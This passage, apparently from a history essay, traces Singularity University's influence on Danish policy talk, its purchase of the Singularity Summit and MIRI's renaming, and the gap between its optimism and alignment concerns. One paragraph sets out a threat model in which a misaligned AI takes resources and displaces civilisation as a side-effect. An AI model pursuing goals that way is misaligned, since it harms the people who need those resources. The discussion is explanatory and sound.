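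SU appears once in Hockenhull and Cohn's study, at an event of the Danish engineers' association. The chairman told the audience that they were "the heroes of IT". The keynote speaker, from what Hockenhull and Cohn call the "tech evangelist organisation SingularityU", then joked that Danish power plugs look like smiling faces, which suits a country with a reputation for happiness. Hockenhull and Cohn consider the joke innocent, but they think that making people feel special, or specially Danish, makes it easier to persuade them that the country's future depends on what they do next. At another conference, two government ministers similarly told companies how much their progress mattered to Denmark.

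Talks often began with history, usually shown as a line curving upwards. One professor showed how quickly successive technologies, starting with the telephone, had reached 50 million users, and called the pattern "Exponential Innovation". A speaker from Microsoft showed the growth of the world's data from 1985 to 2025 without giving a source or explaining the figures. The talk took place in 2017 or 2018, so the last part of the line was a forecast, but it looked the same as the rest. Another speaker, discussing Amazon's share of the market, said, "This isn't a curve, this is evidence." Hockenhull and Cohn compare such claims with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which was SU's opening lesson. The people making the claims had no stated connection to SU.

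Many of the speakers made fun of hype. An editor from *The Economist* asked the audience which three examples every talk on AI had to include, dismissed them as clichés and promised ideas instead. He then used several examples, two of which the researchers had already heard at another event. A Danish minister admitted that everyone knew the story of the American shop that had worked out from a girl's purchases that she was pregnant, and then retold it.

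Hockenhull and Cohn call this mixture "hot air", because it is empty but can still carry people somewhere, like the air in a balloon. In their account, the mockery is part of how hype works. A listener who laughs at the buzzwords feels sceptical enough to accept the milder claim that there must be some truth in the hype and that the organisation should act. An official who came back from an SU talk joking about exponentials could therefore still have absorbed its message.

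That last step is an interpretation, and the researchers word it cautiously. They observed what people said at events but did not compare attendees' later decisions with those of people who had stayed away. Their best example of a changed organisation is a Danish electricity and water supplier. Its representative said the main lesson from a course was the need to get "our own processes and data under control". The company later built new services on data about customers' usage. But forthcoming EU rules on reading electricity meters remotely were pushing it in the same direction, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the course. The study also does not connect the course with SU.

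### Other carriers of the message

The Danish evidence shows that SU had contact with the government and shared a vocabulary with it. The vocabulary is hard to trace to SU because so many others used it, and several of them had better access to the government. Microsoft's head in Denmark sat on the Disruption Council. According to the council's programmes, McKinsey presented its analysis at the fourth meeting and an OECD director discussed free trade at the sixth. The government also had other sources in Silicon Valley. The Stanford Silicon Valley-New Japan Project's *Technology and Labor Market Disruption* records that the employment minister and Danish union leaders discussed technology and jobs at Stanford in March 2018.

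The strongest rival was probably the World Economic Forum, which holds an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, popularised the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the claim that AI and other new technologies will change society as thoroughly as steam power and electricity did. The council's pamphlet used the phrase. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, a critical article, describes the vision as one of "exponential technological change and convergence", which also describes SU's course. A Danish official who talked about exponential change in 2018 might have got the phrase from SU, Davos, Leonhard or a conference slide.

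The Forum also had firmer ties to Danish politics than SU, which had a minister's praise and an investment agency's help. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, reports that an opposition member of parliament who had joined the Forum's Young Global Leaders launched a commission to prepare Denmark for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an idea the Forum was promoting. The government later partnered with the Forum on the idea, agreeing to support its centre on the subject in San Francisco. The Forum's page on SU contains little beyond the mission statement and mentions no joint training for political leaders.

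Some of the message is much older than either organisation. In *Vi forlænger vore hjerner med datamaskiner*, a history of Danish futures research, Skov Andersen (2022) finds the Disruption Council's main ideas in the late 1960s. Arne Sørensen, a former minister who had travelled widely in the United States, came home convinced that America was far ahead and that Denmark had to catch up. In 1968, forty years before SU was founded, he sent every member of the Danish parliament a report asking for state support for futures research. He argued that changes were becoming larger and more frequent, and would continue to do so for decades.

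## Its effect on public discussion of AI and AI risk

Many organisations taught leaders to talk about exponential change, but the word "singularity" is easier to trace to Singularity University (SU), because SU bought a famous brand built on it. On 6 December 2012, SU announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's name and web domain. The institute, an AI-risk research group often confused with SU, agreed to change its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Neither side gave a price in its announcement.

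### What each side wanted

SU wanted the Summit, which its chief executive, Nail, called "a valuable asset" for SU's courses and network. It planned to expand the conference to cover all eight tracks it taught. AI and robotics made up one track, and the others included energy, medicine and design. The deal also meant that SU no longer had nearly the same name as another organisation.

The Singularity Institute wanted money and fewer distractions. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that after twelve years of building a movement, the institute had enough supporters to turn to research. Most of the proceeds from the sale to Singularity University would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" to work out how to build an AI that reliably benefits people. This research was still tiny. That November, four people had spent a week in Berkeley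 on one mathematical problem, and they thought their result was worth one to three papers. If the institute spent the money as planned, Singularity University, a company that promoted optimism about technology, helped to pay for early research on how AI could go wrong.

MIRI gave up its previous name without much regret. It said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University and had then done market research on alternatives. It chose a very general name because researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan".

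The Singularity Summit was already a general conference, rather than a specialist AI one, before SU took it over. *The Singularity Wars*, a history of SU and MIRI on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the event as closer to SU's interests than to MIRI's. The 2012 talks in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive include Steven Pinker on the history of violence and Linda Avey on personal genomics. Diamandis had spoken at the Summit, and Kurzweil had helped to found it in 2006. Kurzweil had also sat on MIRI's board, though a commenter who had read the minutes thought he was unaware of this for most of that time.

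### How the word lost its old meaning

The institute had used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, driven by self-improving AI, while Kurzweil used it to mean the result of accelerating change in technology as a whole. Muehlhauser said at the time of the sale that the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000, so SU's purchase cannot have started the change. Kurzweil's 2005 book probably did more to broaden it, since it had popularised his version before SU existed.

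SU used the word "singularity" even more loosely. Even Kurzweil's singularity would transform human life beyond recognition, but SU mostly taught technologies that were already on sale or seemed close to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, called this "technoyay". People inside and outside SU have said that it isn't about the singularity and isn't a university.

*The Singularity Wars* reports that SU's graduates would say "I was at Singularity last week", as others might mention Harvard, and takes this as a sign that the old meaning of "singularity" was finished. A commenter objected that SU did fit Kurzweil's definition, because it helped people contribute to accelerating change. The author then accepted that the word could now mean accelerating technological change in general. One blog post and its comments are thin evidence of how the public uses the word, but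 they do show that people close to the institute, who had the most reason to defend the narrow meaning, were ready to give it up.

### Abundance and alignment

SU's picture of AI is clearest in the lecture Diamandis gave to the 98 executives in The Daily Beast's report. He told them that AI would soon surpass the best doctors, invent drugs for fatal diseases and help make medical care essentially free. He said it would also give everyone the world's best education, making teachers and universities unnecessary. He defined technology as "what makes the scarce abundant", and in his account AI was one of several tools, along with solar power and 3D printing, for ending hunger, poverty and disease.

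He foresaw difficulties mostly in sharing the gains. He expected widespread unemployment, but thought things would go well if governments redistributed some wealth, perhaps through a minimum income. He expected inequality to remain, but between "super-haves and haves", with the super-haves owning space yachts. Neil Jacobstein, who taught AI at SU, also wanted a basic income, which he called "a floor on misery".

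Alignment researchers, who study how to make an AI pursue the goals that people intend, worry about what an AI might do on its own. Unlike a hammer, an AI that can run a laboratory or a company must choose many of its own actions. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to take resources that people need. The Singularity Institute wrote in 2012 that an AI that could manufacture its own robots might displace civilisation "merely as a side-effect" of using up carbon, oxygen or physical space, without any hostility to people. The institute said it had argued this since its founding in 2000, but that is not quite accurate, because it at first wanted to speed up the development of advanced AI.

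Both views draw on Good's idea that intelligent machines will design better ones. If AI reliably does what people want, faster improvement brings Diamandis's cures sooner, and the main remaining question is who gets them. If it does not, faster improvement leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Diamandis's predictions therefore depend on someone solving the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, which the institute was hiring mathematicians to work on.

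The institute was also less confident about dates. Kurzweil named a year for human-level AI, while the institute's newsletter publicised a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The study found that many forecasters in both the 1950s and the 2000s had put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' forecasts did not differ clearly from anyone else's. The institute advised people to admit that nobody knew whether AI was near or far and to plan for both. It has since added a note that the findings rest on an error in the data, but the advice still seems sensible without them.

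### Whether SU left out the risks

In *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential*, the blogger Socrates (2018) thought SU had forgotten about danger. He attacked its new slogan, "Be Exponential", for replacing an end, solving humanity's great problems, with a means, and pointed out that the Black Death was exponential too. His complaint was about people who use powerful technology for bad or thoughtless purposes, and it would apply even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. He called technology "a magnifying mirror" that amplifies whatever people bring to it, so he shared SU's view of it as a tool.

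SU did not ignore the risks of AI. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter on the "promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him includes advanced AI. According to The Daily Beast, he and Diamandis also took seriously the catastrophes described in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity.

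When the technology magazine New Atlas asked Jacobstein how to manage the risk, he called for continual research on verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that software meets its formal specification. Validity matters because software can meet the specification and still do something nobody wanted. A 2015 research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark uses the same four terms as headings, in the same order, so Jacobstein was probably passing on the safety researchers' ideas. Participants in SU's current Executive Program face a practical version of the problem in its AI-building workshop.

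Jacobstein told New Atlas that holding back because something might go wrong was no longer possible, and that there was "a reasonable shot at managing the downside risk". The Daily Beast's reporter found many of SU's speakers "cheerfully apocalyptic", certain that enormous disruption was coming and confident that it would improve the world. An executive who listened carefully would have learned that AI could be dangerous, but would have heard much more about how wonderful the future was going to be.

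### SU's own media

SU could also publish its views directly. It bought the news site Singularity Hub in 2012 and Futurism in 2019. Government Technology's *Tech Transformation* contrasts the dystopias of popular films with SU's wish to help leaders imagine "more upbeat prospects". A student on SU's summer course wrote on Singularity Hub that exponential technologies were powerful and that "this power can be harnessed for good". The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of technological optimism, quoted the line with some irony.

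Futurism brought an audience of 10 million readers, according to Singularity University (2019). Futurism's founder, Alex Klokus, had taken the Executive Program in 2015, when the site was already a year old. Digiday's *Gravity blanket seller Futurism acquired by Singularity University* gives a commercial reason for the purchase. SU earned most of its money by training companies' executives, and Futurism's advertising studio could make branded content for those customers. Nail also wanted SU's experts to contribute to the site, in what he called a "grand experiment".

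SU's experiment with Futurism had little time to work. According to Press Gazette's *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021), the media company Recurrent announced its purchase of the site on 26 July 2021, 28 months after SU had bought it. Recurrent described Futurism as an independent media organisation under SU's ownership. The site had gained most of its 10 million readers before SU bought it, and nobody appears to have compared its AI coverage before and after that purchase.

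SU's forecasts also reached the public through other publishers. *Express Yourself!* (Tedesco, 2022) discusses a set of forecasts that SU issued in 2018 and a jobs blog at the Brazilian newspaper *Estadão* carried. SU expected medical diagnosis by AI and flying cars in large cities by 2020, an end to all manual work by 2032, and everyday life changed beyond recognition by 2038. Tedesco, a historian, focuses less on whether the forecasts come true than on the authority behind them. In Tedesco's view, SU competes with universities for public legitimacy by presenting their slow, collective research as obsolete.

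*La Singularity University* (Boët, 2019), a French master's thesis on SU's website and media, makes a related criticism of the name. People tend to regard what a university teaches as neutral knowledge, and Boët argues that SU uses this trust to spread a techno-utopian ideology. Both critics explain well how SU sought authority, but not whether the public granted it. Press coverage alone doesn't show that it did, since a newspaper can carry a forecast because it is entertaining.

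### Where today's talk of AI comes from

The heads of the leading AI companies now make promises that would have suited an SU lecture. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the other by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and found the same four habits in both:

- Each author disclaims the role of prophet and then makes prophecies.
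- Each treats advanced AI as the next stage of history, though it depends on decisions by companies and investors.
- Each admits that there are risks but leaves the optimistic forecast intact.
- Each makes companies like his own seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

SU's lecturers had most of these habits too, and some of the numbers look similar. Amodei guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which has the same form as SU's claim of 20,000 years of change in a century. But Kurzweil got his figure by extending a trend, whereas Amodei asked what would hold a very capable AI back. He listed five limits, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett thinks this list mainly makes speculative numbers look calculated, but it is still a different argument from SU's. Amodei also wanted to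 avoid "sci-fi baggage" such as uploaded minds, which are central to the future Kurzweil predicts.

Barkett attributes the similarity between the two essays largely to the companies' shared position. They compete and have different cultures, but both are building a technology that few outsiders understand, and both need the public to accept them as its stewards. The same explanation would also apply to SU's lectures, since SU too used a vision of the future to sell what it offered. A close reading of two essays cannot show where their ideas came from, and Barkett makes no claim about whether readers believed them.

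Altman has also revived the word "singularity". His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" described scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early form of self-improvement, which is much closer to the institute's old meaning of the word than to SU's. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. SU may have influenced Altman too, but the influence he acknowledged came from Yudkowsky's institute, which had sold the word to SU.

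Other sources were open to anyone. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge told a 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether people could avoid this or at least guide it, so both the forecast and the worry about AI were circulating 15 years before SU began. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* traces mainly American visions of a more-than-human future back to the 1960s and finds three partly conflicting kinds, which rely on individual freedom, on markets and on calculating everyone's long-term interests. A speaker who sounds like SU could be drawing on any of them.

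Bostrom had a more visible effect than SU on public discussion of AI risk. His book prompted Elon Musk to describe AI as potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and that remark reached people who would never read the book or take an SU course.

AI's own progress has probably shaped public discussion more than any of these writers have. SU also responded to that progress. AI had only a small place in its first summer course, but *Artificial Intelligence Chair At Singularity University* (High, 2016) listed it among the topics that had become more prominent in the curriculum. Since then, far more people have used a chatbot than have ever attended an SU lecture. Someone who has watched chatbots improve each year can conclude that AI is advancing quickly without having heard of Kurzweil's curves.
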